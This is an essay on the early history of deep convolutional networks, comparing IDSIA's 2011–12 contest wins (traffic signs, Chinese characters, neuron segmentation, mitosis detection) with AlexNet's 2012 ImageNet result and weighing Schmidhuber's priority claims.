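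The committee and the best human also made different kinds of mistakes. More than 70% of the human's errors were on speed limits, where a tiny image can make a 3 look like an 8. The committee misread 0.53% of the speed-limit signs, compared with 1.68% for the human. Since a third of the test images show speed limits, that is about 22 errors against 70. The human did better on the other signs, with about 29 errors to the committee's 46, and made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across, while the committee misread some of them.

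The network beat people at reading small, degraded pictures of numbers, by enough to win overall. Drivers rarely face that task, because a real sign grows larger as the car approaches and the road around it helps the driver guess what it is. The organisers made much the same point about their own experiment. The result still stands as a contest between programs, but calling it "superhuman vision" would be very generous.

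### Handwritten Chinese characters

Chinese handwriting was a different kind of test because it has so many classes. The contest at the 2011 International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR) used 3,755 common characters, many of which differ by a stroke or two. Eight groups entered 25 systems across its four tasks. IDSIA won the task of recognising single characters "offline", meaning from a scanned image without a record of how the pen moved. Its network got 92.18% of the characters right.

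The contest organisers had run a similar competition in 2010, in which every entry used traditional methods, according to Zhang, Bengio and Liu (2016). IDSIA's win in 2011 was therefore the first for a convolutional network in this series. The IDSIA team were not specialists in Chinese writing, and the specialists had spent years designing features for this problem.

Two years later, the Lugano group reported better results on the same contest data in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (2013). The group described these results as "approaching human performance", and nobody claimed superhuman performance in this contest.

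Schmidhuber dates the win in the Chinese contest to May 2011, but the conference met in Beijing that September. The earlier date presumably refers to the evaluation of the entries. The Chinese contest came before the traffic-sign final only if the May date is used, though both came well after the online traffic-sign stage in January.

### Neurons in electron micrographs

Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, depends on tracing the outlines of neurons through stacks of very thin slices of brain. Tracing by hand is very slow. Even with software to help, people in one project spent 20,000 hours on about 1,000 neurons from a mouse retina.

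To attract new ideas, a group of neuroscientists and computer scientists set up a contest for the 2012 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI). They supplied 30 slices from the nerve cord of a fruit-fly larva, each 512 pixels square, on which an expert had marked the cell borders. Entrants had to mark the borders on 30 more. The organisers describe the contest in *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* (2015). They announced it in October 2011 and had received no entries by 11 January, so they moved the deadline from 1 February to 1 March. Thirteen teams took part, and six held first place at some point. IDSIA took the lead on 24 February and kept it. The workshop followed at the Barcelona conference, which ImageJ's *Segmentation of neuronal structures in EM stacks challenge* page dates to 2–5 May 2012.

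Counting correct pixels is a poor way to score such a contest. Suppose an image contains two neurons of equal size and a program leaves a one-pixel gap in the border between them. Almost every pixel is correct, but the gap joins the two cells into one, and a person will have to find and repair the mistake. The organisers therefore scored pairs of pixels. One part of the score is the probability that two random pixels from the same neuron end up in the same segment of the program's drawing. Here it is 1, because the program has not split either neuron. The other part is the probability that two random pixels from the same segment belong to the same neuron, which is only 0.5. The final score, called the Rand score, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.67 here.

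IDSIA turned the task into image classification, which its networks could already do. For each pixel, a network looked at a square window 65 or 95 pixels wide and decided whether the pixel in the middle was part of a cell membrane. The 30 training images gave the group 3 million labelled pixels to learn from. The group trained four networks for several days each and averaged their outputs. Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues stress in *Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images* (2012) that they added only light smoothing at the end, while several rivals used extra steps specific to the problem.

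The organisers later recalculated the scores on 20 test images not used for the public leaderboard. They also tried a second measure based on information theory.

| Entry | Rand score | Information score |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.971 | 0.941 |
| IDSIA | 0.944 | 0.968 |
| BlackEagles | 0.929 | 0.916 |
| ETH Zurich | 0.927 | 0.923 |
| SCI, Utah | 0.915 | 0.967 |

IDSIA came first on both measures, but its lead was modest. The standard error of its Rand score was 0.011, nearly as large as its lead over BlackEagles, and on the information score it was level with SCI. The organisers also found that thick borders worsened both scores, though border thickness doesn't matter to neuroscientists. When they thinned everyone's borders to about one pixel, using the best entries up to November 2013, the Rand scores rose to 0.978 for IDSIA, 0.973 for BlackEagles and 0.990 for the human expert.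 Thinning also removed the programs' advantage over the human on the information score, so thick borders explain that advantage.

Cireşan and colleagues nevertheless described their pixel-error rate as "superhuman". Pixel error counts individual wrong pixels, and they called it unsuitable for judging this task. Their network made 60 errors per thousand and the second human expert made 67. They also wrote that only their program beat the human on pixel error, but their results table shows that a rival entry from Sümbül and colleagues did too, with 65. On the two measures that track whole neurons, the human was clearly better than the network.

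### Dividing cells in breast tissue

Pathologists grade breast tumours partly by counting dividing cells. The count is one of three features in the Nottingham grading system, which the World Health Organization recommends, according to the contest description from CNRS, the French national research centre. Dividing cells are small, vary widely in shape and are easy to confuse with other dark spots on the slide.

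The 2012 International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR) held a contest in detecting dividing cells. It supplied 50 images, each 2,084 pixels square, from the biopsies of five patients, with 35 for training and 15 for testing. The training images contained 226 dividing cells and the test images 101, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histopathology Images Using Faster R-CNN*. The organisers counted 17 participating teams, but one entrant, in *Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, reported coming tenth out of 14. The contest had separate sets of images from two slide scanners and a special microscope, so the figure of 14 may cover only some of the sets.

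IDSIA again classified each pixel from a small window around it. It found about 70% of the dividing cells, and 89% of the cells it marked were really dividing. *Deep Learning for Semantic Segmentation vs. Classification in Computational Pathology* gives IDSIA's F-score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, as 0.782.

At least one other team used a convolutional network. *Classification of mitotic figures with convolutional neural networks and seeded blob features* describes an entry that combined one with hand-designed measurements of colour, texture and shape and achieved a best F-score of 0.659. IDSIA's advantage therefore came from more than using a convolutional network.

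The contest included only five patients, so it could not show whether a program would handle differences between patients' tissue. A second contest in 2013 used 23 patients, 12 for training and 11 for testing. IDSIA won again, against 13 other teams that submitted results. This second win is better evidence than the first that the network had learned something general about dividing cells.

Sources differ on the date of the 2012 win. Schmidhuber (2012), in *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, gives it as 10 September 2012. The official programme, IAPR's *ICPR 2012 Contests* (2012), schedules the presentation of results for 11 November. Both can be right if the teams learned the outcome before the conference. The difference matters because the ImageNet results came out in between, in October.

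### Small windows and many labels

The four subjects have little in common, yet from the network's side the tasks were rather alike.

| Contest | What the network had to decide | Classes | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Which sign fills a small cropped photograph | 43 | About 39,000 images of 1,300 signs |
| Chinese characters | Which character fills a small scan | 3,755 | Several hundred samples of each character |
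| Neurons | Whether the middle pixel of a window is membrane | 2 | 3 million pixels from 30 images |
| Dividing cells | Whether the middle pixel of a window belongs to a dividing cell | 2 | 35 large images with 226 dividing cells |

In every contest the input was a small image with the object to be recognised already in the middle. The organisers had cropped the signs and characters in advance, and for the two biomedical contests IDSIA's program made the crops by moving a window across the image. Only the Chinese contest had more than 43 classes, and there each class had hundreds of examples that filled the frame. An ImageNet photograph, by contrast, might show a dog at the edge of a cluttered room, and the program had to choose among 1,000 labels. A sceptical vision researcher in early 2012 could reasonably have said that IDSIA had not yet attempted this kind of task.

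IDSIA's four wins are hard to attribute to a lucky choice of features, though luck might explain one. The small group kept beating specialists in fields where it had no experience, and had never worked with electron micrographs before the neuron contest. It used essentially the same kind of network for street signs, handwriting and stained tissue, changing mostly the number of layers and how the images were prepared.

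### How people reacted at the time

Stallkamp and colleagues, who organised the traffic-sign contest, credited convolutional networks with learning features suited to the task, but noted that they needed a great deal of computation. They found it "striking" that their linear classifier, which needed little computation, reached 95.68% accuracy, and they encouraged future entrants to work on faster methods that could run in a car.

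Schmidhuber recalls, in general terms, "enormous interest from industry" after 2011. The change took longer in Chinese handwriting, where Zhang and colleagues describe deep learning as gradually taking over the competitions between 2010 and 2013.

The effect was strongest in connectomics. Researchers had tried convolutional networks on electron micrographs as early as 2007, but their colleagues had been sceptical. By the time of a 2014 connectomics conference, such networks had become a dominant approach to finding cell borders. The contest organisers thought IDSIA's win at the Barcelona workshop may have been the turning point. They compared this shift with one in the much larger field of object recognition, where, they wrote, opinions of convolutional networks changed "with surprising speed" after AlexNet's result on ImageNet.

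## The case that the breakthrough came in Lugano in 2011

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Lugano team, argues that the revolution in computer vision began with his group's contest wins, and that the Toronto team followed more than a year later with much the same method. He made this case in *2011: DanNet Triggers Deep CNN Revolution* (2021), an essay for the tenth anniversary of DanNet, his group's convolutional neural network (CNN). He counts the ten years from 1 February 2011, when Cireşan and colleagues posted their report on the GPU program.

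### Schmidhuber's argument

The case starts with the four contests that IDSIA won between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, neuron tracing and cell detection. Schmidhuber writes that DanNet was the first "pure" deep convolutional network to win computer vision contests, and that it won every contest it entered in those two years. A contest win is better evidence than a record on a dataset such as MNIST, because anyone can download the MNIST answers and keep adjusting a program until its score improves. Contest organisers normally keep the answers secret and set a deadline.

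He adds that the traffic-sign network was the first to beat people at visual pattern recognition in an international contest. It made half as many errors as the average volunteer, though its lead over the best volunteer was smaller.

Schmidhuber calls AlexNet "similar" to DanNet but identifies two techniques that only AlexNet used. The first is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes a positive sum on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Unlike the hyperbolic tangent, it doesn't flatten out for large sums, so corrections pass back through it more easily. The second is dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Schmidhuber accepts that both helped, but writes that they "are not really required to win vision contests". In his view, the only really important task at the time was to use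 GPUs to speed up known training methods.

This case depends on the claim that speed was all that was missing. If that is true, the Lugano group had already done the hard part, since it had a fast program in early 2011 and had won contests by that summer, and ImageNet was just another contest.

The argument is good, and nobody seriously disputes the wins behind it. But winning four contests without ReLU or dropout shows only that those contests did not require them. IDSIA did not enter the ImageNet contest, so its unbeaten record doesn't show whether its network would have won there. Any team's record also depends on which contests it chooses to enter.

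Schmidhuber's essay slightly overstates Lugano's lead because it dates IDSIA's results by contest but says AlexNet "joined the party" in December 2012, when the paper came out. The ImageNet deadline was 30 September, only twenty days after the date he gives for IDSIA's fourth win. Even by contest dates, though, Lugano was almost fourteen months ahead, counting from the traffic-sign final in San Jose to the ImageNet deadline.

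A table in Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also lists how much each winner improved on the competition. IDSIA's figure for traffic signs is 68%, which matches its reduction in errors compared with Sermanet and LeCun's entry. AlexNet's figure is 41.4%, and those for IDSIA's other three wins range from 3.8% to 28.9%. The contests used different scores, so the comparison is rough, but by Schmidhuber's own figures AlexNet's margin was larger than all of IDSIA's except the one for traffic signs.

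### How the claim developed

Schmidhuber put up a web page about the traffic-sign result in 2011, headed as the first superhuman visual pattern recognition. In the group's conference paper the next year, Cireşan and colleagues were more careful about handwriting, claiming only "near-human performance" on MNIST. It is hard to establish what the early web pages looked like at the time, because Schmidhuber keeps revising them. His page on the 2012 cell-detection contest, for instance, now cites his 2021 anniversary essay.

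The claim was broader at first. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (December 2013) credits his lab with eight contest wins from 2009 to 2012, rather than four, because it counts deep learning of every kind, including recurrent networks, whose feedback connections suit them to sequences such as handwriting. The report calls the network an "MCMPCNN", for multi-column max-pooling convolutional neural network. Schmidhuber already wrote there that other groups had implemented "very similar techniques", and he cited an earlier convolutional network on a GPU.

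The dispute became more personal in 2015, after LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Hinton reviewed deep learning in the journal *Nature*. They wrote that researchers brought together by a Canadian institute had revived interest in deep networks around 2006. Schmidhuber replied with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, calling this misleading because it referred only to the three researchers' own labs and left out people who had used deep networks for decades.

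Two years later he published a page on the history of contests won by deep convolutional networks. The name DanNet was in use by 2019, when it appeared in the title of a Reddit discussion about four wins "prior to AlexNet". The name is shrewd because, like AlexNet, it honours the person who wrote the code, and so presents the two networks as the same kind of thing.

In March 2019, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Vanian (2019) wrote in Fortune's *Eye on A.I.* that their research had led to huge breakthroughs in translating languages and in identifying objects and people in photographs. The Lugano group had won its contests in the second of these fields, so the award gave the 2011 claim new importance. Schmidhuber published a critique in June 2020, followed by the anniversary essay, and expanded the critique into a technical report in 2022. In 2021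 he also went beyond "similar" and described AlexNet as "building on" DanNet, a claim about influence that dates alone cannot establish.

Schmidhuber used his harshest words for the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which had little to do with 2011. John Hopfield and Hinton received it for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism", in a post that Mike Ciavarella copied to a forum for mechanics researchers. He accused the two of republishing methods that Alexey Ivakhnenko had developed in Ukraine and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan in the 1960s and 1970s. If he is right, that counts against the prize whether or not DanNet came before AlexNet.

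Schmidhuber made his most revealing statement about the 2011 work in an August 2025 note on who invented convolutional networks. He wrote that DanNet's success was "mostly about engineering & scaling up the basic insights from the previous millennium", helped by much faster hardware. He replied to people who think that making convolutional networks work mattered as much as inventing them by saying that it largely depended on whether a lab was rich enough to buy the latest computers. He compared the difference to that between research and development, and his examples of "making them work" included his own group's network as well as LeCun's.

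The December 2025 version of the *Annotated History* also contains the sentence about engineering, which was not there three years earlier. Schmidhuber had never claimed to have invented convolutional networks, and he told SwissCognitive in a 2021 interview that the basic design was Fukushima's. Calling the 2011 work mostly engineering concedes more than that, and it weakens the case for Lugano. Someone who ranks invention far above engineering can use that ranking against LeCun and Hinton, but then has to rank DanNet lower too.

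Since then he has written more about ideas than about contests. In *Who Invented Deep Residual Learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) gave a timeline of deep residual learning, the technique behind the century's most cited scientific article, a paper on very deep networks. He traces the technique back to his own lab. In *Munich 1991*, published in June, Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) traced the foundations of the whole AI boom to work he and his students did in Munich two decades before DanNet. In a Substack reply, *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier finds that the work he dates to 1991 corresponds well to the parts of today's systems. But in the subtitle, akmaier asks readers not to erase "the Decades That Made It Scale", which include the Lugano contest wins.

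Schmidhuber still makes the older claim. In the February 2026 version of *Deep Learning: Our Miraculous Year 1990–1991* (2020), he writes that the first deep GPU convolutional networks to win image-recognition contests came from Switzerland, and that everybody in computer vision now uses this approach.

### Replies from the other side

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio do not seem to have published a direct answer to the claim about the 2011 networks, though LeCun has replied to Schmidhuber's claims in general. In 2016 he told the New York Times that Schmidhuber "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve for many, many things". Schmidhuber fairly objected that LeCun had not provided a single example. The exchange does not help to decide what happened in 2011.

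The nearest thing to a reply from Toronto is the AlexNet paper, which cites the Lugano work. So Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did not hide the earlier network, however much they owed to it.

LeCun gave an indirect view of the timing in an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, where he recalled that convolutional networks "became the rage for image recognition" in 2013 and that companies deployed them widely within months. He was in a good position to notice an earlier turning point, because his group had come second to IDSIA in San Jose. But he was describing when other people adopted the method, while Schmidhuber is mostly describing when it first won, so both can be right.

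Perhaps the silence is not very surprising, since the basic facts are hard to deny and a reply would have to be about how much the contests mattered.

### What "first" can mean

Several groups were first at something, and the winner changes with the definition.

| First to... | Group | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Run a neural network on a GPU | Oh and Jung | 2004 |
| Train a convolutional network on a GPU | Chellapilla and colleagues | 2006 |
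| Train a deep network on a GPU without pre-training | Uetz and Behnke | 2009 |
| Win a vision contest with convolutional networks alone | IDSIA | 2011 |
| Beat the average volunteer in a vision contest | IDSIA | 2011 |
| Win on a large and varied set of photographs | Toronto | 2012 |
| Persuade most vision researchers | Toronto | 2012–13 |
| Beat the human estimate on ImageNet | Microsoft | 2015 |

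Schmidhuber credits both groups in the first two rows. He says DanNet was "much deeper and faster" than the 2006 network, and the reported speedups support him. But this is a difference of degree, because the Microsoft researchers had already trained a convolutional network on a graphics card. The Lugano group did the same on a larger scale, with much better results.

If an earlier, smaller version of the same method is enough for priority, IDSIA's DanNet comes ahead of Toronto's AlexNet, but Microsoft's 2006 GPU-trained network also comes ahead of DanNet, unless something besides date and size separates them. If the credit should go to whoever made the method work at an impressive size, Toronto has the better case, because AlexNet trained on about thirty times as many images as IDSIA had for traffic signs and had to tell apart far more classes.

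The strongest argument for Lugano is that IDSIA won, beating every rival method on test images its network had not seen. Chellapilla and colleagues had made a network faster, but until IDSIA's win a sceptic could still say that convolutional networks had never come first in an important competition. This argument does not depend on the claims about speed or similarity to AlexNet.

Schmidhuber's claim depends on the word "pure". *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, his 2014 survey, has a heading in its contents that dates the first official competitions won "with MPCNNs", or max-pooling convolutional networks, to 2009. The heading describes competitions won "by" recurrent networks but only "with" convolutional ones, which suggests that the convolutional networks were one part of a larger system. Presumably that is why he claims the first win for a pure network. IDSIA's winning traffic-sign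 entry in January 2011 was not pure either, and the best pure entry came from New York. So the first win for convolutional networks alone came later that year, and the race was fairly close.

The claim to have beaten people first also depends on the test. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft announced the first result to surpass human-level performance on the ImageNet challenge. This is compatible with the Lugano claim because the Lugano network recognized traffic signs, while Microsoft's sorted photographs into a thousand categories, but neither result can be called the "first superhuman vision" without naming the task.

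IDSIA persuaded one specialist field, the mapping of neurons, but most vision researchers changed their minds only after ImageNet. In the 2025 version of the *Annotated History*, Schmidhuber writes that most computer vision researchers knew about DanNet by late 2011 or early 2012. He offers this as evidence of influence, but if he is right, most of the field had heard about the Lugano results and still kept using hand-designed features for most of a year. Jitendra Malik recalls that the mainstream did not take small images seriously, which would explain why.

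Schmidhuber's own corrections also show how credit for being first can shift to earlier work. In his interview with SwissCognitive, he credited ReLU to a 1973 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg and max-pooling to a 1993 paper by Juyang Weng and colleagues. His 2022 update to the anniversary essay traced ReLU to a 1969 paper by Fukushima and max-pooling to a 1990 speech recogniser. He also now credits the first two-dimensional convolutional network trained by backpropagation to Wei Zhang and colleagues, who used one to recognise characters in Japan in 1988, a year before LeCun's network for reading postal codes, which is often described as the first. Schmidhuber deserves credit for correcting himself publicly, but the corrections are also a reason to treat any "first" in this field, including DanNet's, as the earliest case found so far.

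### How histories divide the credit

Most general accounts still start with Toronto's AlexNet. *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Robot Vision* (2018), for example, dates the boom in computer vision to it. Online encyclopedia articles now tend to credit both groups, describing AlexNet as the first widely recognised success of deep convolutional networks at large scale and mentioning the Lugano group's four wins and 60-fold speedup as background.

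Short biographies of Schmidhuber sometimes claim more than he does. According to CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen* page, nobody had won an official vision contest "through deep neural nets" before his team did in 2011. That wording omits the qualifier "pure", without which the wins of 2009 contradict the claim.

Others who admire Schmidhuber do not mention the contests. In September 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI appointed him its chief scientific advisor and had good reason to list his achievements in its announcement, *The Next Frontier* (2026). The announcement calls him the father of modern AI and praises his work on world models, on self-improving programs and on the techniques of 1991. It also praises Fukushima as the original architect of convolutional networks, but it does not mention DanNet.

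## The case that the breakthrough was the ImageNet result of 2012

Most histories of deep learning start with AlexNet because it beat every rival by a wide margin on large, cluttered photographs of a thousand kinds of object, and because most vision researchers then gave up their old methods within a couple of years. Schmidhuber's objections are much stronger against the second reason, AlexNet's influence, than against the first, its result.

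### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published in December 2012. In 2017 they reprinted the paper in Communications of the ACM with a new prologue and epilogue. The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph as input and has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes in the paper.

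| Layer | Operation | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11×11, moving four pixels at a time | 96 maps, 55×55 | 34,848 |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5×5 | 256 maps, 27×27 | 307,200 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3×3 | 384 maps, 13×13 | 884,736 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3×3 | 384 maps, 13×13 | 663,552 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3×3 | 256 maps, 13×13 | 442,368 |
| 6 | 4,096 fully connected units | 4,096 numbers | 37,748,736 |
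| 7 | 4,096 fully connected units | 4,096 numbers | 16,777,216 |
| 8 | 1,000 output units | 1,000 numbers | 4,096,000 |

Max-pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers, using blocks three units wide that overlap by one. The network has about 61 million weights, which the Toronto team rounded to 60 million parameters, or about forty times as many as IDSIA's traffic-sign network. The last three layers contain 96% of the weights, but the convolutional layers account for about nine tenths of the arithmetic.

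The units in every layer but the last are ReLUs, which the team ranked first among the network's unusual features. In the first two layers, the network also damps any unit whose neighbours are very active. It divides the unit's output by

(2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squared outputs of five neighbouring filters at the same position, including the unit's own. An output of 100 falls to about 44 if the other four filters are silent, and to about 23 if they are also at 100. Hinton gave the reason in *Convolutional nets for object recognition*, a lecture for an online course that he recorded soon after the contest: a faint edge hardly matters when there are much stronger ones around it.

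A GTX 580 graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for a network of this size, so Krizhevsky split the network across two cards. Each card held half the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Filters in layer 2 took input only from the 48 maps on their own card, while those in layer 3 took input from all 256 maps on both cards.

Even 1.2 million photographs were not really enough to train 60 million parameters. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits. By the same rough count, AlexNet had about five parameters for each bit and IDSIA's traffic-sign network had about seven, so the Toronto team had increased the network and the data roughly in proportion. To stop AlexNet from memorising its training images, the team used dropout with a probability of one half in the first two fully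 connected layers. They also shrank every photograph to 256 pixels square and trained on random 224-pixel crops and their mirror images, with small random changes in colour and brightness. For each test image, the network averaged its predictions over ten crops.

Training started from small random weights and used only labelled images, with no unsupervised pre-training. The program updated the weights after every 128 images and went through the training set about 90 times, which took five to six days. Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton told his students that such hardware cost a few thousand dollars.

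### The margin

Krizhevsky and his colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 data because the organisers had released the answers to that year's test but kept the 2012 answers secret.

| System | Test data | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2010 contest | 2010 | 28.2% |
| Best published result before AlexNet | 2010 | 25.7% |
| AlexNet, one network | 2010 | 17.0% |
| Runner-up in the 2012 contest | 2012 | 26.2% |
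| AlexNet, one network | 2012 | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, average of five networks | 2012 | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, average of seven networks | 2012 | 15.3% |

The famous 15.3% error rate makes the result look slightly better than it was, because two of the seven networks behind it had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The official results from ImageNet (2012) list that entry separately as using extra data. The fairer comparison is 16.4% without the extra data against 26.2%, a reduction of 37%. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network "almost halved" the error rate, which overstates even the 41% reduction achieved with extra data.

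But the result hardly depends on which entry one picks. A single network with no extra data would have won by eight percentage points. Luck can't explain that gap, because the standard error of such a score is about 0.2 points on 50,000 images, the size of the validation set. The abstract on the NIPS conference website, presumably from an earlier draft by Krizhevsky and colleagues, gives an error of 18.9% on the 2010 data instead of 17.0%. That would also have beaten everyone else comfortably.

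The runners-up had error rates within one percentage point of each other. A team from the University of Tokyo had 26.2%, Oxford 27.0%, and a joint team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA 27.1%. All three trained linear classifiers on Fisher vectors, much as Xerox had done when it won in 2011 with 25.8%. Xerox reported that better training had since improved its system by about 2% on validation data, so the 2012 images were probably a little harder, and the scores from the two years are only roughly comparable. Still, several of the best groups in the field had settled on the same method and were gaining a point or two at a time. Hinton said in his lecture that contests of this kind don't normally produce big gaps.

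AlexNet also won the second task, in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, with an error of 33.5% to Oxford's 50.0%. The organisers' later analysis on the ImageNet website found a weakness in AlexNet's results on this task. AlexNet was ahead in 825 of the 1,000 categories, but Oxford did better on the 239 whose objects were hardest to locate, many of them small. AlexNet located only 1% of volleyballs correctly, and Oxford beat it by 65 percentage points in that category. AlexNet had no such weakness in plain classification, where the Tokyo team's biggest lead in any category was six points, for fountains, and AlexNet's was 52, for weasels. The Toronto team did not enter the third task, telling breeds of dog apart.

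### What the sceptics had asked for

Jitendra Malik, once a leading sceptic, who recalled his field's contempt for "toy datasets", told Hinton before the contest that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. He likes to think the conversation helped inspire AlexNet. If he remembers it correctly, he named a test before a neural network passed it, which is unusually good evidence that his objection was sincere.

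The objection was also sensible. In his lecture, Hinton called it "a fairly reasonable thing to think" that lessons from handwritten digits would not carry over to photographs of ordinary scenes. The ImageNet competition had a thousand classes, compared with ten in MNIST, and a colour photograph, even shrunk to 256 pixels square, holds a few hundred times as many numbers as an MNIST digit. A photograph also flattens a three-dimensional scene, in which objects hide parts of one another and the light varies, and it often contains several things that could each be the right answer.

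Hinton's comparison with MNIST leaves out IDSIA's contests, which had involved some of the same difficulties as ImageNet. IDSIA had dealt with bad light in the traffic signs, thousands of classes in the Chinese characters and crowded images in the two biomedical contests. But the crowded images came from microscopes, and the network only had to make a yes-or-no decision about the middle pixel of each small window. ImageNet combined varied light, clutter and a thousand classes, which is the best technical argument for dating the breakthrough to 2012. Until then, nobody could be sure that a convolutional network that classified traffic signs well could also classify whole photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

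### A paper rejected for using neural networks

Some researchers had a different objection to neural networks, which better scores might not have answered. Krizhevsky and colleagues write in their 2017 prologue that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators about four years earlier. They say the stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

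The prologue doesn't name the paper or quote the reviews, and Hinton was an old ally of LeCun's, so the reviewers may also have had other reasons. But the story fits what others remember. A researcher quoted in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* had to pressure students to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, because the students feared conferences would reject their papers.

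To anyone who held this view, a contest win mattered little, because a network could read traffic signs better than a person and still leave recognition unexplained. AlexNet was no easier to explain than DanNet, but after it, researchers who insisted on an explanation and kept their hand-designed features had to accept about 50% more errors.

### The workshop in Florence

The Toronto team presented its result in October 2012 at a workshop in Florence, during the European Conference on Computer Vision. It spoke last on the ImageNet programme, after Oxford and Tokyo, with 25 minutes for the talk and half an hour for discussion. Krizhevsky and colleagues began their slides with a diagram of a single artificial neuron, so they evidently did not expect the vision experts there to know how one worked. On another slide, they called the hyperbolic tangent, the function IDSIA had used, "very bad"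 because it was slow to train.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, had planned to stay at home in California with her baby but changed her mind when she saw the scores. Her first reaction was disbelief. She recalled that most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

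*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) has the liveliest account of the session, from an anonymous French vision researcher interviewed more than five years later. He described a packed room in which a young outsider announced a lead of ten points, then failed to understand a question about whether his network could cope if the image moved. LeCun answered it from the back of the room. Li asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun was delighted to reply that they were exactly the same. The interviewee got most of the scores slightly wrong and gave Krizhevsky's age as 17, so his account is more a good story than a reliable record. His explanation of the mood is more useful, which is that the experts were proud of understanding every part of their systems, and a "big black box" had just made ten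 years of careful tuning look pointless.

If LeCun did say that the models were exactly the same, he was agreeing with Schmidhuber that the method was old and only the result was new. But in the account that Understanding AI takes from a book by the journalist Cade Metz, LeCun stood up after the talk and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

Malik, who was in the room, recalled that everyone was impressed but that they argued over how far the result would generalise. Some wondered whether it would extend from labelling whole images to finding the objects in them, and whether other groups could reproduce it. Another worry was that no theory guaranteed backpropagation would keep finding good weights. It improves the weights in small steps and can settle on a set that no small step improves, even when much better sets exist.

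### How the field checked the result

Believers and sceptics went back to their laboratories to find out, and Malik thought the answer was clear within a year or two. His main example is R-CNN, a system that Ross Girshick developed with Malik and other colleagues. It used an established vision technique to pick out regions of a photograph that might contain an object, enlarged or shrank each region to a standard size, and ran a version of AlexNet on it. R-CNN achieved the best results yet on PASCAL VOC, the older contest in finding objects. The result answered the doubt about object detection, and the method suited the small objects that AlexNet had missed in 2012.

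In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University tested whether features learned from ImageNet were useful on other image collections. They trained a network on ImageNet, kept its features and retrained only the final classifier on two older collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. The retrained network easily beat the best earlier results on both. These collections were too small to train a large network from scratch. The result meant that a group with few labelled images could use features learned from ImageNet, which was probably more useful to most vision researchers than the contest result.

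Zeiler and Fergus also show how neural network researchers divided the credit at the time. They wrote that several recent papers had shown convolutional networks doing well on harder tasks. They cited the Lugano group's results on NORB and CIFAR-10, and then cited AlexNet with the words "most notably".

Within months of the 2012 result, Google bought the Toronto trio's company for $44 million. Krizhevsky and colleagues write in their epilogue that the vision community moved to deep networks over the next year or two, and that by 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three.

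In March 2025, the Computer History Museum in California released AlexNet's source code after five years of talks with Google, which owned it. Hsu, the museum's curator of software history, wrote that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards. The museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) extends the claim to machine-learning researchers in general. That is harder to believe, since Hsu himself notes that Hinton's students had already had success with neural networks in speech recognition.

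Hsu does mention DanNet, calling its four wins a milestone, but he says that they were on smaller datasets and "were not able to move the field of computer vision". He dates all four to 2011, though two came in 2012. Hinton reviewed Hsu's text before publication and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications, so the text is partly the winners' own account, though Hinton's summary for the museum was modest about his share. He said that Sutskever thought they should do it and Krizhevsky made it work.

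### Was data the missing ingredient?

Schmidhuber holds that fast training on GPUs was the only important thing missing, but Krizhevsky and his Toronto colleagues disagreed. In their epilogue, they gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks but wrote that Li's group had supplied "the essential missing ingredient", a labelled dataset large enough to show what neural networks could do.

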